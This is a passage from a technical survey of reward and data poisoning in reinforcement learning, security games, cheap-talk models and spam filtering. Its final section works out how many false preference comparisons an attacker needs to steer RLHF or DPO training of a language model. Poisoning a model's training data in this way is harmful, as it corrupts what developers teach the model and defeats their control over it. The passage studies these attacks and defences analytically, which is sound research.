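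A victim that plays arm 1 with probability p earns an average reward of 0.55 − 0.1p + α(2p − 1). If p is below one half, its average reward falls without limit as α grows. If p is above one half, the worst case is α = 0, where the victim earns 0.55 − 0.1p, which falls as p rises. The victim therefore maximizes its worst-case reward by setting p to one half, which earns 0.5 whatever α is. A trusting victim would play arm 2 and earn 0, and one that knew the true rewards would earn 1. Knowing that rewards must lie between 0 and 1 would cap α at 0.55 but wouldn't change the victim's choice.

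With more arms, the attacker lowers each one that is too good until it is exactly ε below the target. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2023), in a revised version of the same paper, give an example with seven actions and a margin of 1. The target is truly worth 3, and two other actions are worth 10 and 9. The attack raises the target to 8 and lowers the other two to 7, leaving them tied for second place. The defence plays the best-looking action and all those tied for second equally often. This earns about 7.3, compared with 3 for a trusting victim and 10 for one that knows the true rewards.

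### When actions lead to other states

For each policy in a full Markov decision process, let ψ list the share of time the policy spends taking each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. A policy's return, scaled to an average per step, is then the sum of its shares multiplied by the matching rewards. If R̂ is the poisoned reward function, Banihashem and colleagues prove that the true one must have the form

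R = R̂ + Σ α × (ψ_neighbour − ψ_target)

The neighbours are again the policies that differ from the target in one state. The sum covers only the neighbours that score exactly ε below the target under the poisoned rewards, and each of these has its own unknown, non-negative α. In the two-arm case, the target's list is (0, 1) and its neighbour's is (1, 0), which gives the line above.

As an α grows, the true return of any given policy rises or falls at a constant rate. The victim considers only policies whose true return never falls as any α grows, and picks the one with the highest return under the poisoned rewards. Finding this policy is a linear programming problem, which computers can solve quickly. With 100 states, it took under two seconds on an old laptop.

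The chosen policy's true return is at least its return under the poisoned rewards, provided that the attacker behaved as assumed. The victim can calculate this lower bound before it acts. The target policy's true return can be arbitrarily low.

### How much of the damage the defence prevents

The victim can't tell from a guaranteed minimum how much it still loses to the attack. Banihashem and colleagues measure this loss as the gap between the victim's true return and the best possible one. They can put an upper limit on it only if any rise in an α benefits the defence policy at least as much as the target policy. This condition holds in the two-arm example, because a rise in α lowers the target policy's return by the same amount and leaves the defence policy's unchanged. It can fail when departing from the target policy in one state leads the agent more often to other states where it follows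 the target policy again. The target policy can then outperform the defence policy by any amount, depending on which of the possible true rewards is the actual one.

The condition always holds when actions have little influence on which state comes next. If they have none, and an undefended victim would suffer damage D in an environment with S states, the defended victim's damage is at most the larger of S × ε and

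D/2 + (S − ½) × ε

For the two arms this gives 0.55, and the actual damage is 0.5. The paper also proves that no defence can guarantee leaving much less than half of D in every problem, because many actions may tie for second place and the victim can't tell which of them the attacker lowered most.

This difficulty doesn't arise with two arms, and a victim that aimed to limit damage rather than maximize its guaranteed minimum would do better to play arm 1 every time. It would earn 0.45 + α, so it would lose at most 0.1, and only if the rewards were genuine. The 50:50 policy guarantees 0.5 instead of 0.45, but gives up half of whatever the attacker was hiding.

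### Misjudging the margin

The victim may not know the margin ε, so Banihashem and colleagues let it set an upper limit, ε_D, on what ε might be. If the gap between the target and its closest neighbour is at most ε_D, the victim treats the gap as the work of an attacker. Otherwise, it accepts the rewards as genuine. The table shows what the victim earns in the two-arm example, where it always sees rewards of 0.45 and 0.55.

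| | ε_D is 0.1 or more | ε_D is below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned (true rewards 1 and 0) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Genuine (true rewards 0.45 and 0.55) | 0.5 | 0.55 |

If there was an attack, overestimating the margin does no harm, because the victim can infer the true ε from the gap, but underestimating it removes the protection entirely. If there was no attack, a high ε_D makes the victim hedge against an attacker who doesn't exist. The victim loses only 0.05 of expected reward here, but the loss grows with ε_D. A victim that set ε_D at 0.5 and saw genuine rewards of 0.2 and 0.7 would lose 0.25. A two-armed victim that assumed no limit on the attack would play each arm half the time, whatever rewards it saw.

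A victim that could estimate the probability that it had been attacked would not need to hedge. If the only possibilities are the two rows of the table, it should play arm 2 when the probability of an attack is below 1 in 11, and arm 1 when it is higher. Mixing the arms never beats playing the better one. Banihashem and colleagues suggest a Bayesian version along these lines as future work.

### The experiments

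The smallest test is a chain of four states in which the agent can move left or right, with ε at 0.1 and ε_D at 0.2. Under the true rewards, the best policy scores 0.34 and the attacker's target policy scores −0.42. The defence policy scores 0.03 under both the true and the poisoned rewards, recovering about 60% of the loss between the best policy and the target. It differs from the target policy in only one state, where it usually goes left instead of right.

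Banihashem and colleagues also used a nine-state navigation task, where the target policy scores −0.26 and the best policy 0.45, and an 18-state grid, where the target policy scores −1.75 and the best policy −0.70. They varied both ε and ε_D from 0.1 to 0.9. The defence clearly beat the target policy whenever ε_D was at least as large as ε.

The defence lost little when random noise gave the attacker slightly wrong rewards, presumably because even a misinformed attacker leaves gaps of exactly ε in the rewards it reports. Noise added after the attack did more harm because it blurs those gaps. The victim could recover some of the loss by accepting gaps within 0.1 of ε instead of within 0.0001, but without noise this looser rule made it suspect neighbours that the attacker hadn't touched.

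This seriously limits a victim that must learn its rewards by trial and error. After 10,000 pulls of an arm with noise of 0.1, the average reward is still typically off by 0.001, which is ten times the stricter tolerance.

### What the victim must know about the attacker's costs

The attacker in these tests minimises one measure of change, and the victim knows which one. The 2023 version examines how much of this knowledge the victim needs. If the attacker might not care how much it changes the rewards, any reward function could be the true one, and no policy has a guaranteed minimum return. The same can happen if the attacker minimises only the largest change to any single reward, because it can then change all the other rewards by up to that amount without increasing the measure.

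The victim is better off if it knows that the attacker minimises the sum of the changes, or that it minimises the distance used so far. In either case, the victim can compute the best defence efficiently. If it knows only that the measure belongs to a standard family that includes these two, a guarantee still exists, but finding the best policy is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast on all large problems. A simple fallback is to avoid the target policy's action in every state. The true return of such a policy is at least its poisoned return for every measure in the family. With two arms, this means playing arm 1 every time.

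The defence can also work despite some mistakes by the victim about the attack method. If the attacker leaves the target's reward alone and lowers arm 1's reward from 1 to −0.1, the true rewards are no longer on the victim's line. The victim still plays each arm half the time and earns 0.5, well above the −0.05 it thinks is guaranteed.

### An attacker who expects the defence

Banihashem and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows about the defence can defeat it by choosing a margin above ε_D, though a larger margin requires larger changes to the rewards. In the two-arm example, if the victim sets ε_D at 0.2, the attacker can report rewards of 0.395 and 0.605, a gap of 0.21. This changes each reward by 0.605 instead of 0.55, only 10% more, and the victim goes back to playing arm 2 every time and earning 0.

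The attacker can also keep the margin small and add a decoy. Suppose a third arm is also worth 0 and the attacker reports 0.40, 0.55 and 0.45 for the three arms. Only arm 3's gap to arm 2 appears to equal the margin, so the victim divides its time between arms 2 and 3. It expects at least 0.5 and gets 0. The total change is about 20% larger than in the minimal attack. Raising ε_D doesn't help, because the victim uses only the smallest gap.

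Poisoning may make the victim's guarantee false even when the victim's choice is no worse. If the attacker reports 0.9 and 1.0 for the original two arms, the victim still plays each half the time and earns 0.5, but it believes it is guaranteed at least 0.95.

Betting against the attacker is the easiest policy to exploit, even though it looked better than mixing earlier. If a victim with ε_D at 0.2 always plays the second-best arm when the gap is small, the attacker can make it choose arm 2 by reporting rewards of 0.6 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2. This requires changing each reward by only 0.4, less than the attacker needs against a victim that suspects nothing.

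*Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning* (Nika, Singla and Radanovic, 2023) treats the choice of margin as a repeated game. In each round, the attacker picks a margin and the victim picks the margin it will assume. The attacker then sees the victim's choice and adapts. The victim learns which assumption works best using Exp3, a no-regret algorithm designed for rewards that an opponent may control. Over T rounds, the victim's total shortfall from the best fixed assumption grows only like √T, and no method can improve on that rate.

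In the navigation task, the victim chose among 20 possible margins. Its regret levelled off over 10,000 rounds, while regret kept rising for a victim with no defence and for one that always assumed a margin of 0.5. Another victim ignored the poisoned rewards and used Exp3 to choose directly among all 512 policies. It improved only late in the run because it had so many policies to try.

But after every round the victim learns how well its policy really did. This makes it far better off than the victim in the original problem, which never sees a true reward. The benchmark is also lenient, since the best fixed assumption may do badly against an attacker who adapts. And the victim still has to know the attack method. Nika and colleagues prove that if the attacker can switch between two methods, a victim that doesn't know which one is in use can do worse than a defence that does, by a constant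 amount per round.

### Planning for the worst permitted attack

McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, consider it unrealistic to assume that the victim knows the attacker's exact algorithm. An attacker could lie about its method to lure the victim into a policy that suits the attacker. They assume instead that the victim knows which manipulations are possible, for example because larger ones would be noticed. They then model defense as a leader-follower game in which the victim leads, committing to the policy that does best when the attacker replies with its best permitted attack.

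If the victim's policy is fixed, finding the best attack is an ordinary Markov decision process, which the attacker can solve with standard planning or learning methods. Finding the victim's best defense is NP-hard if the attacker can falsify what the victim observes. If the attacker can't, and the task has a fixed length and finitely many possible rewards, the victim can work backwards from the last step. For each action, it calculates the attacker's best reply and what would follow, then picks the action that leaves it best off.

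A 10 × 10 grid illustrates this. The victim has 20 moves to get from one corner to the opposite one. It earns 1 for each step at the goal and loses 20 each time it enters lava. The shortest route takes 18 moves and earns 3. The attacker can interfere only in two unmonitored regions near the other corners. If the victim ignores this threat, an attacker can reduce its score to −100 by falsifying its position, to 0 by moving it, or to −160 by changing its actions. The defended victim walks between the two regions and still earns 3. That result depends on the layout, which includes a safe route as short as the best one.

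None of these tests involves altered rewards, and the theory treats them differently than the rest of this section does. In the model of McMahan and colleagues, the victim's payoff is whatever reward it receives, corrupted or not, so changing a reward causes the victim a real loss or gain. The approach therefore doesn't directly help a victim that wants to do well as measured by the true rewards.

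A victim can apply the same principle to hidden rewards, though, and the result depends heavily on which changes the attacker could have made. Suppose the two-armed victim sees 0.45 and 0.55 and knows only that the attacker could have changed each reward by up to 0.55. Every policy then loses the same 0.55 in the worst case, so the best one is to play arm 2, as a trusting victim would. Suppose instead that the victim knows the size of the overall change, measured as before, was at most 0.78, about what the minimal attack needs. The attacker can then do less harm if the victim spreads its choices, and the best policy is to play arm 1 about 45% of the time. The victim would earn 0.45, nearly as much as with the original defence. It would not have to assume that the attacker minimised anything, but it would need a reliable figure for the attack budget.

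### Learners trained against attackers

A victim can also learn from practice what poisoned rewards look like. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2026) trains a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, on many small decision problems. On a new problem, the transformer's parameters stay fixed, and it chooses each action based on the record of its earlier actions and rewards. This is called in-context learning. An attacker who alters the rewards in that record changes what the transformer does next.

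AT-DPT starts as a Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), a model that learns to predict the best action from a record of past actions and rewards. Its training then continues on 200 problems at once, each with its own attacker. The attackers learn to reduce the model's true reward and are penalized if they exceed a budget. The model learns to predict the action that is truly best from the poisoned record.

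The main test has five arms, with average rewards between 0 and 1 and noise of 0.3. In 40% of the 500 rounds, the attacker adds to the reward a fixed amount that depends on the arm. The table gives total regret, measured in true rewards. Choosing arms at random would give about 167. The last learner, crUCB, is a version of UCB that ignores each arm's highest and lowest rewards.

| Learner | Attacker trained against it | Random tampering | No tampering |
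|---|---|---|---|
| AT-DPT | 24.2 | 38.7 | 13.0 |
| DPT | 59.4 | 37.2 | 11.5 |
| Thompson sampling | 94.3 | 34.2 | 8.7 |
| crUCB | 82.5 | 31.8 | 15.8 |

Sasnauskas and colleagues suggest that AT-DPT does well because it has learned which kinds of problems are likely and how to correct for the tampering. An attacker that spreads its budget evenly shifts each arm by about 1.3, more than four times the noise, so an arm's rewards fall into two separate groups, and the larger group is genuine. AT-DPT has probably learned to recognise this pattern. The victim in the two-armed case made the same kind of inference, but AT-DPT would have learned it from examples instead of deriving it from a formula.

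It would also explain the middle column, where AT-DPT does worse against random tampering than against the attackers it trained with, even though random tampering is a much weaker attack on the ordinary learners. AT-DPT also does slightly worse there than the learners with no special training.

The gap is much larger when the attacker adapts. In a further test, the attacker was another transformer that read the record and adjusted its tampering as the game went on. AT-DPT's regret rose to 88.1 when it had trained only against attackers that add fixed amounts, close to the 97.9 of DPT with no adversarial training. Training against adaptive attackers lowered its regret to 37.1. But this version had higher regret against the fixed attackers (38.0 compared with 22.8) and without any tampering (21.3 compared with 13.8). The researchers advise training for the class of attacks one expects, so the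 victim again needs to know something about its attacker.

Larger attacks were less of a problem when they were of a kind AT-DPT had trained against. An AT-DPT trained against attackers with a budget of 1 had a regret of 28.5 when the budget was 3 and 34.9 when it was 5. In a grid task with two goals, AT-DPT collected a reward of 242 under attack, about the same as a standard learner that had practised on that grid for 100 episodes. Without an attack, AT-DPT collected 267 and DPT collected 307.

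The training also requires clean practice problems and a source of correct answers. Replacing 30% of those answers with the second-best arm raised AT-DPT's regret under attack from 24.2 to 41.2.

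## Learners that treat data as reports from an interested party

The agents in the previous section tried to work out what their rewards had been before an attacker changed them. Sometimes no original record exists, because the data are what an interested party chose to tell the learner. The lying poacher was such a party, but the ranger believed every report. Most of the learners in this section know that their informant has a stake in the result.

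### A defender that learns from its attacker

*Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) studies security games, in which a defender spreads a few guards over many targets and an attacker picks one to attack. Los Angeles airport and the US Coast Guard have used schedules based on such games. The defender often doesn't know how much the attacker values each target, so it tries different schedules and infers the values from the attacker's responses.

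In their example, one guard protects targets A and B. The defender loses 1 if an attack on either succeeds. Success is worth 3 to the attacker at A and 1 at B, and failure is worth nothing. If the attacker responds honestly, the defender learns to guard A three quarters of the time and B one quarter. Both targets are then worth 0.75 to the attacker, and under the usual tie-breaking rule it attacks A, so the defender loses 0.25 on average. If the attacker behaves as though A were also worth only 1, the defender splits the guard's time equally. The attacker still attacks A, but now gains 1.5 on average and the defender loses 0.5.

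This attacker pretends that its gains are the defender's losses, which would make the game zero-sum. Gan and colleagues prove that no other lie earns the attacker more, provided the defender's maximin schedule gives every target some cover and none full cover. As with the ranger, no lie can push the defender below its maximin value. In a security game, the defender's payoff depends only on which target the attacker chooses and how well the defender covers it. Each target therefore has a minimum level of cover that no lie can reduce, which is one half in this example. The zero-sum lie leaves every target with only its minimum cover, and the attacker then picks the one it really prefers.

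The defender gains nothing from learning here, because its maximin schedule depends only on its own payoffs and it could have calculated that schedule without watching the attacker. Like the poacher, the attacker has to know its victim's payoffs to choose the best lie. That lie is hard to doubt because many real attackers do want whatever hurts the defender.

### Committing to a response for every report

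The defender can protect itself by committing to a policy that fixes its response to each set of payoffs the attacker might claim. Suppose the attacker values A at either 3 or 1. The defender announces that if the attacker appears to value A at 1, it will guard A 50% of the time and B only 49%. An attacker who really values A at 1 would then attack B, so one who values A at 3 must also attack B to keep up the lie. That attacker gets 0.51, but would get 0.75 by being honest, so it no longer gains by lying. The defender now loses 0.25 to the attacker who values A at 3 and 0.51 to the one who values it at 1. Without the policy, it would lose 0.5 to either.

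A longer list of possible attackers makes the problem harder. Suppose the attacker might also value A at 2. The defender guards A two thirds of the time against an honest attacker with that value, and loses 0.33. An attacker who values A at 3 could pretend to value it at 2 and earn 1. The defender could again reduce the cover at B to deter this lie, but an attacker who really does value A at 2 would then attack B, and the defender would lose at least 0.67. The defender does better to guard A two thirds of the time against both attackers. It then loses 0.33 to each, and the attacker who values A at 3 has no reason to lie because it earns 1 by being honest.

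Gan and colleagues first shift all payoffs so that none is negative. They then divide the defender's payoff under a policy by what it would have earned against an honest attacker, and the policy's score is the lowest such ratio across all possible attackers. In the example, adding 1 to each payoff gives a score of 0.67/0.75, or about 0.89, which no policy can beat. They don't score policies by worst-case payoff because no policy earns more than the maximin value against a truly zero-sum attacker, so believing every report would already be optimal by that standard.

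For a security game with a finite list of possible attackers, Gan and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds the best policy, and this policy always makes honesty the attacker's best choice. The algorithm took eight minutes with 5,000 possible attackers and 500 targets. The problem is harder in general leader-follower games. In their earlier paper on imitative deception, Gan and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the policy with the best average payoff to a useful degree. Letting the leader randomise over strategies makes the problem tractable, but only if the policy is also required to make honesty the follower's best choice. Birmpas and colleagues expect that finding the best policy will be very challenging if the follower can claim any payoffs at all.

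Sometimes a leader should ignore the reports it receives. In one game from the same earlier paper, with payoffs between 0 and 1, a leader that believes every report gets close to 0, while one that plays a single well-chosen strategy regardless of the report gets 0.5.

Gan and colleagues propose a heuristic for a defender that can't list the possible attackers. The zero-sum lie relies on the defender steering an indifferent attacker to one particular target. The heuristic instead picks at random among the tied targets, favouring those where an attack hurts the defender least. This lowers a liar's payoff but not an honest attacker's, because the tied targets are worth the same to an honest attacker. In the two-target example, the liar's payoff falls from 1.5 to 1, which is still more than the 0.75 it would earn by being honest, so the defender is no better off.

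The heuristic's measured benefit depends on which lies the attacker can tell. In randomly generated games, a defender that ignored the possibility of lying usually lost very little, so no policy could recover much. When the list of possible attackers always included the zero-sum one, such a defender lost much more. The heuristic usually recovered part of that loss, and the best policy sometimes recovered nearly all of it. A defender with independent evidence that the attacker's priorities differ from its own could rule out the zero-sum claim and would probably need little further protection.

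### Cheap talk

A policy works only if the defender sticks to it. Once an attacker has claimed to value both targets equally, the defender would rather guard B half the time than 49% of the time. A learner that always does what looks best after hearing a report can't credibly commit to such a policy.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analyse this situation for an informed sender and a receiver who acts on the sender's message. Economists call such communication cheap talk when sending a message doesn't directly affect the sender's payoff and the receiver can't check it. Crawford and Sobel show that, in equilibrium, the sender reveals only which of several intervals contains the true value. The receiver learns more when the two sides' preferences are closer. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the proof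 that such equilibria exist, but confirmed the theorem.

*Learning with Conflicts of Interest* (Aryal, Termehchy and colleagues, 2026) applies the model to machine learning. A user holds a private dataset and can send the learner that dataset or any other. The learner knows which datasets are likely and how the user's goal differs from its own. In one example, the learner fits a loan-scoring model to data on three applicants, and the true data give a weight of 0.33 to both income and credit score. The user wants more generous scores, with both weights at 0.43, so the user's bias is 0.1 on each weight.

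Aryal and colleagues distinguish their setting from data poisoning, where the learner trains directly on the corrupted records. Their learner treats the dataset as a message and infers what true data would have led the user to send it. They write mainly about users who want to protect themselves from biased systems, but the results also apply to a learner with a biased informant, because they depend only on the gap between what the two sides want.

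### A bias of 0.1

Suppose the learner must choose a number. The right value, w, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The learner wants to choose w, but the informant wants it to choose w + 0.1. Each side's loss is the squared distance between the learner's choice and the number that side wants.

If the learner took reports at face value, the informant would report w + 0.1. A learner that knew this would subtract 0.1, so the informant would add 0.2, and so on. No exact report survives this reasoning, but a vague one can. Suppose the informant says only "low" when w is below some cutoff t and "high" otherwise. The learner then chooses the middle of the interval, t/2 or (1 + t)/2. At the cutoff, the informant must be indifferent between these two choices, so its ideal must lie halfway between them:

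t + 0.1 = (1 + 2t)/4

This gives t = 0.3. The learner chooses 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". The informant's ideal at the cutoff is 0.4, halfway between the two.

A third message is impossible. With a bias of b, each interval must be longer than the one below it by 4b, which is 0.4 here. Intervals of 0.3 and 0.7 fill the available length of 1, but three intervals would need at least 1.2. With a bias of 0.01, seven messages would fit. With a bias of 0.25 or more, only one fits, so the learner ignores the informant.

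Within an interval of length L, the learner's average squared error is L²/12. The value falls in each interval with probability equal to its length, so the overall average is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031. A naive learner that believed the inflated reports would usually be off by 0.1, a squared error of 0.01. Its average squared error would be slightly lower because no report can exceed 1.

| Learner | Average squared error |
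|---|---|
| Knows the true value | 0 |
| Commits to following reports, but never above 0.9 | 0.0087 |
| Believes inflated reports | 0.0093 |
| Aware of the bias, hears "low" or "high" | 0.031 |
| Ignores the informant | 0.083 |

### Why awareness can cost more than being fooled

The aware learner does worse than the naive one because the informant reports less precisely to a learner that corrects for its bias. The naive learner receives an exact number with a small error added. The aware learner's estimates are right on average, but it loses most of the detail. The informant also does worse with the aware learner, with an average loss of about 0.041, whereas it gets almost exactly what it wants from the naive one. Both would be better off if the learner could commit to taking the reports at face value.

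A learner does best if it can commit to a rule for responding to reports, as the defender commits to its policy. It could follow every report up to 0.9 and treat anything higher as 0.9. The informant would still inflate its reports by 0.1, but the limit would prevent the largest overestimates.

In this example, the naive learner's error is low only because the bias is small. It exceeds the aware learner's error once the bias is above about 0.33, a third of the range. The aware learner's error never exceeds 0.083, because it can always ignore the report. A zero-sum attacker is the extreme case, where believing the report is dangerous and the defender may as well ignore it.

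The informant may also be unsure which kind of learner it faces. Ottaviani and Squintani (2006), in *Naive audience and communication bias*, analyse a receiver who might be naive. In their equilibrium, the sender inflates its language and the resulting action is biased, but the sender conveys more precise information than when the receiver is certain to be strategic.

Models usually have more than one parameter, which can help an aware learner. In the loan example, the user wants both weights to be higher by the same amount, so it has no reason to lie about the difference between them. Aryal and colleagues show that if the learner can infer nothing about the sum of the weights from this difference, there is an equilibrium in which the user reveals the difference exactly and is vague only about the sum.

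They also compared strategic reports with uninformative ones, which leave the learner to rely on its prior. The tests used two kinds of model and four datasets, including credit approvals and school admissions. With different amounts of bias, strategic reports gave the user a better average result in all eight combinations of dataset and model. The gains were small, between 0.0002 and 0.023 in the paper's units, and usually smaller than their variation between trials. When training was noisy, strategic reports did worse than uninformative ones on census data.

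### Reports the learner can check

The aware learner has difficulty because it can't check anything. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) contrasts cheap talk with Grossman and Milgrom's older approach, in which the informant can withhold evidence but can't lie.

That single change removes the problem in the example. Suppose the informant either proves the value of w or stays silent, and the learner responds to silence with the average value among the silent cases. An informant whose value is above that average would rather prove it, because its ideal is even higher than the true value. So no silent case can be above the average, which is possible only if all the silent cases have the same value. The learner therefore always learns w, and its error falls to zero. This argument requires the learner to know that the informant has proof, because otherwise the informant might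 be silent only for lack of it.

Kartik studies an intermediate case, in which the informant can lie but lying lowers its utility. A learner could create such a loss by auditing some reports and penalising false ones. The informant still nearly always exaggerates, and it gives the same report for some range of high values no matter how large the loss is. How much it reveals below that range depends on the size of the loss.

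### When the defender doesn't know what the attacker wants

The learner in the cheap-talk model knows the informant's bias exactly. In adversarial risk analysis, which Rios Insua and colleagues favour, the defender has only probabilities for the attacker's utilities and beliefs. The defender repeatedly samples utilities and beliefs from these probabilities, works out the best attack for an attacker who has them, and counts how often each attack comes up. It then uses those frequencies as the probabilities of each attack and chooses the action with the highest expected utility.

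To handle poisoned training data, the defender considers each attack that could have produced the data it sees, reverses that attack, and averages its expected utilities over the reconstructed datasets. This assumes it can reverse the attacks. The radon regulator, for example, could not recover the records of seven deleted homes from the remaining records, although it could try to estimate them.

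A defender needs to estimate how an attacker weighs the effort of manipulating data against the gain. Suppose half of all messages are spam, and the word "invoice" appears in 40% of legitimate messages and 5% of spam. A message containing it is then legitimate with probability 40/45, or 89%. But a spammer will add the word on purpose if they think the better chance of getting through is worth the effort. This effort is unknown, so the filter treats it as equally likely to be any fraction of a delivered message's value, from zero to one. If the spammer expects the word to raise the chance of getting through by 0.6, the filter assigns a 60% probability to the spammer adding it.

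The 0.6 is the spammer's belief about the filter. A spammer who thinks the filter no longer trusts the word will expect much less benefit from adding it and will add it less often, which makes the word a good sign of legitimate mail again.

| Benefit the spammer expects from the word | Share of spam containing it | Chance that a message with it is legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 89% |
| 0.1 | 14.5% | 73% |
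| 0.6 | 62% | 39% |
| Unknown, anything from 0 to 1 | 52.5% | 43% |

To predict the spammer's behavior, the filter's owner must therefore estimate what the spammer thinks the owner wants, such as how much the owner minds losing a real invoice. That belief may depend on what the spammer thinks the owner expects from spammers, and so on without end.

The chain doesn't arise if the attacker can see the defence before it acts. The defender still has to guess the attacker's utilities and how likely the attacker thinks each outcome is, but not what the attacker believes about the defence. So an attacker that knows less about the defender can be harder to predict.

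Rios Insua and colleagues stop the chain where the defender no longer has the information to judge the next set of beliefs, because going further would only add guesses about guesses. At that level, the defender can use a non-informative distribution, which favours no possibility, as in the last row of the table. The choice of where to stop matters, because a filter that blocks messages more likely than not to be spam would block messages containing the word in two of the four rows.

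A defender that meets the same opponent repeatedly can keep several models of that opponent, each with a different depth of reasoning, and give more weight to those that predict the opponent's moves well. The defender then doesn't have to choose a single depth at which to stop.

They tested a spam filter that reasons about the attacker in this way. Under the one-word attack described earlier, the ordinary filter missed 50% of spam, while the adversary-aware filter missed 18%. The adversary-aware filter was 92% accurate under this attack, higher than the ordinary filter's 89% on untampered mail. It wrongly blocked 1.9% of legitimate mail. (The paper gives 68% for the ordinary filter, but its accuracy figures imply about 7%, so 68% is probably a misprint for 6.8%.) The result is only indirect evidence that the approach would work against poisoning, because the attack was evasion, the training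 data were clean, and the filter's designers knew what kind of attack to expect.

### Lies about the attacker's own rewards

A defender that reasons about the attacker's utilities has to learn about them from some source, which the attacker can tamper with. In *Inception*, McMahan, Chen and colleagues (2024) study a victim that knows its own rewards but has only a false account of the attacker's. They point out that this attack is possible even when reward poisoning isn't, because people often know their own preferences but seldom know their opponent's.

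Their example is equivalent to a game between a guard and a thief. There are two safes, and only the left one contains anything the thief wants. The players choose at the same time. The guard's payoff is listed first.

| | Thief tries left safe | Thief tries right safe |
|---|---|---|
| Guard watches left safe | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Guard watches right safe | 0, 5 | 1, 0 |

If the guard knows what the thief wants, the only equilibrium without randomising is for both to choose the left safe, and the thief gets nothing. If the thief spreads a rumour that it wants what is in the right safe, the guard watches that one, and the thief empties the left one and gets 5. Unlike the attacker in the security game, this thief doesn't have to behave as though the lie were true. The guard in this model forms its belief before the game and doesn't revise it.

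Caution doesn't necessarily protect the learner. The victim that McMahan and colleagues study plans for the worst attacker behaviour it considers possible, but it judges what is possible from the false rewards the attacker claims. The attacker claims rewards that make one course of action best whatever the victim does. A victim that assumes its opponent is rational then plans only for that course of action.

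The guard could ignore the account and prepare for any choice the thief might make. The guard would then watch each safe half the time and earn 0.5, while the thief would go left and earn 2.5. This protects the guard from the lie but gives up the benefit of knowing what the thief wants, as the maximin schedule did for the learning defender.

McMahan and colleagues extend the attack to Markov games, which are Markov decision processes with more than one player. The attacker works backwards from the last step. In each state, it considers each action it could pretend to favour, calculates the victim's best reply, and finds its own best real move against that reply. This method finds the best lie of this kind in polynomial time, though a more complicated lie might do better. The attacker must know the victim's true rewards to predict those replies, so this is a complete-information attack. The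 paper is theoretical and doesn't test the attack on trained agents.

A guard that suspected the rumour could allow for it, but not by reversing it, because the thief could then tell the truth and be disbelieved. Suppose the guard thinks that only one safe holds anything the thief wants, and that it is equally likely to be either one. The thief always wants the guard to believe the opposite of the truth, so any message that drew the guard to one safe would come only from thieves who wanted the other. In equilibrium the rumour carries no information, and the guard again watches each safe half the time.

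## Language models trained on human preferences

Companies that train language models rely on people's comparisons of answers to learn what people want from a chatbot. Anyone who supplies these comparisons can misreport which answer they prefer.

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. Developers then train it on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and on people's choices between pairs of answers. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, point out that developers often get both kinds of data from third parties and can't always verify them.

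### How comparisons become a utility function

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first trains a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. The usual assumption is that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability

1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The probability is 50% if the scores are equal and 80% if A leads by 1.39. The developer then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty of strength β for drifting from the reference policy, which is the model before this stage. The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(r/β).

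Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the language model itself, so that preferred answers gain probability relative to rejected ones. The resulting model still has an implied reward, β times the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its reference probability.

These rewards serve as the utility function. As in the umbrella example, only the differences in reward between answers to the same prompt matter, but their size now matters too because the model chooses its answers at random. If the reference policy is equally likely to give either of two answers and β is 0.5, the model chooses the higher-reward answer 88% of the time when the difference is 1 and 98% of the time when it is 2.

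An attacker who corrupts the comparisons changes the utility function the model learns, so it needs to know what the honest comparisons would have taught only to work out how many false votes to add. Suppose 100 people compare A and B, and 80 choose A. The attacker must add 61 false votes for B to give B the higher score. With 1,000 honest votes split the same way, it needs 601. An attacker who doesn't know how the 100 people voted can add 101 false votes, which is enough whatever the split.

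### An attacker who knows everything

Real comparisons cover many prompts, and what a model learns from one affects its answers to others. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther et al., 2025) studies how many comparisons an attacker must add to teach a model a complete target policy. It assumes the attacker knows the environment, the clean data, the reference policy and the learning method, and can find two answers that differ by any combination of features it chooses. It also assumes that rewards and policies depend on those features in an essentially linear way, which makes the mathematics tractable but is far from how a real language model works.

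Each comparison that the attacker adds has a limited effect. If the reward that the attacker wants to teach scores the winning answer x higher than the losing one, the comparison pulls the learner towards that reward with strength x/(1 + exp(x)), which peaks at about 0.28. The pull is weak when x is tiny, and also when x is very large, because the learner is then already almost certain which answer wins. But the attacker can repeat one well-chosen comparison until the copies outweigh all the other data.

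For RLHF with a drift penalty, in tasks where each prompt gets a single answer, the attacker needs at most about

(λL² + 2nL)/0.28

added comparisons. Here n is the number of clean comparisons, L is the length of the parameter vector for the reward that the attacker wants to teach, and λ is the strength of a separate penalty that keeps rewards small. If L is 1 and λ is negligible, this comes to about seven false comparisons for every honest one. The bound is so high because it allows for honest data that oppose the attacker as strongly as possible. If the honest data already teach the target policy, the attacker needs none.

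Without a drift penalty, the model always gives the answer with the highest score. The attacker must then make the target policy beat each of its neighbours by a margin, as in minimal-change reward poisoning. The upper bound again grows in proportion to the clean data, and it also grows with the margin and the number of states and actions.

In DPO, the attacker has to move the language model's own parameters. The upper bound grows with the amount of clean data and with the distance between the target and what the honest data would have taught. Nika and colleagues also prove a lower bound for DPO, which is roughly

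λD²/0.28 − n

where D is the distance between the parameters of the reference and target policies. With λ at 1, D at 10 and no clean data, the attacker needs about 360 comparisons. With 1,000 clean comparisons the bound is negative and therefore useless. The proof shows only how large the whole dataset must be, so it counts every honest comparison as if it might help the attacker.

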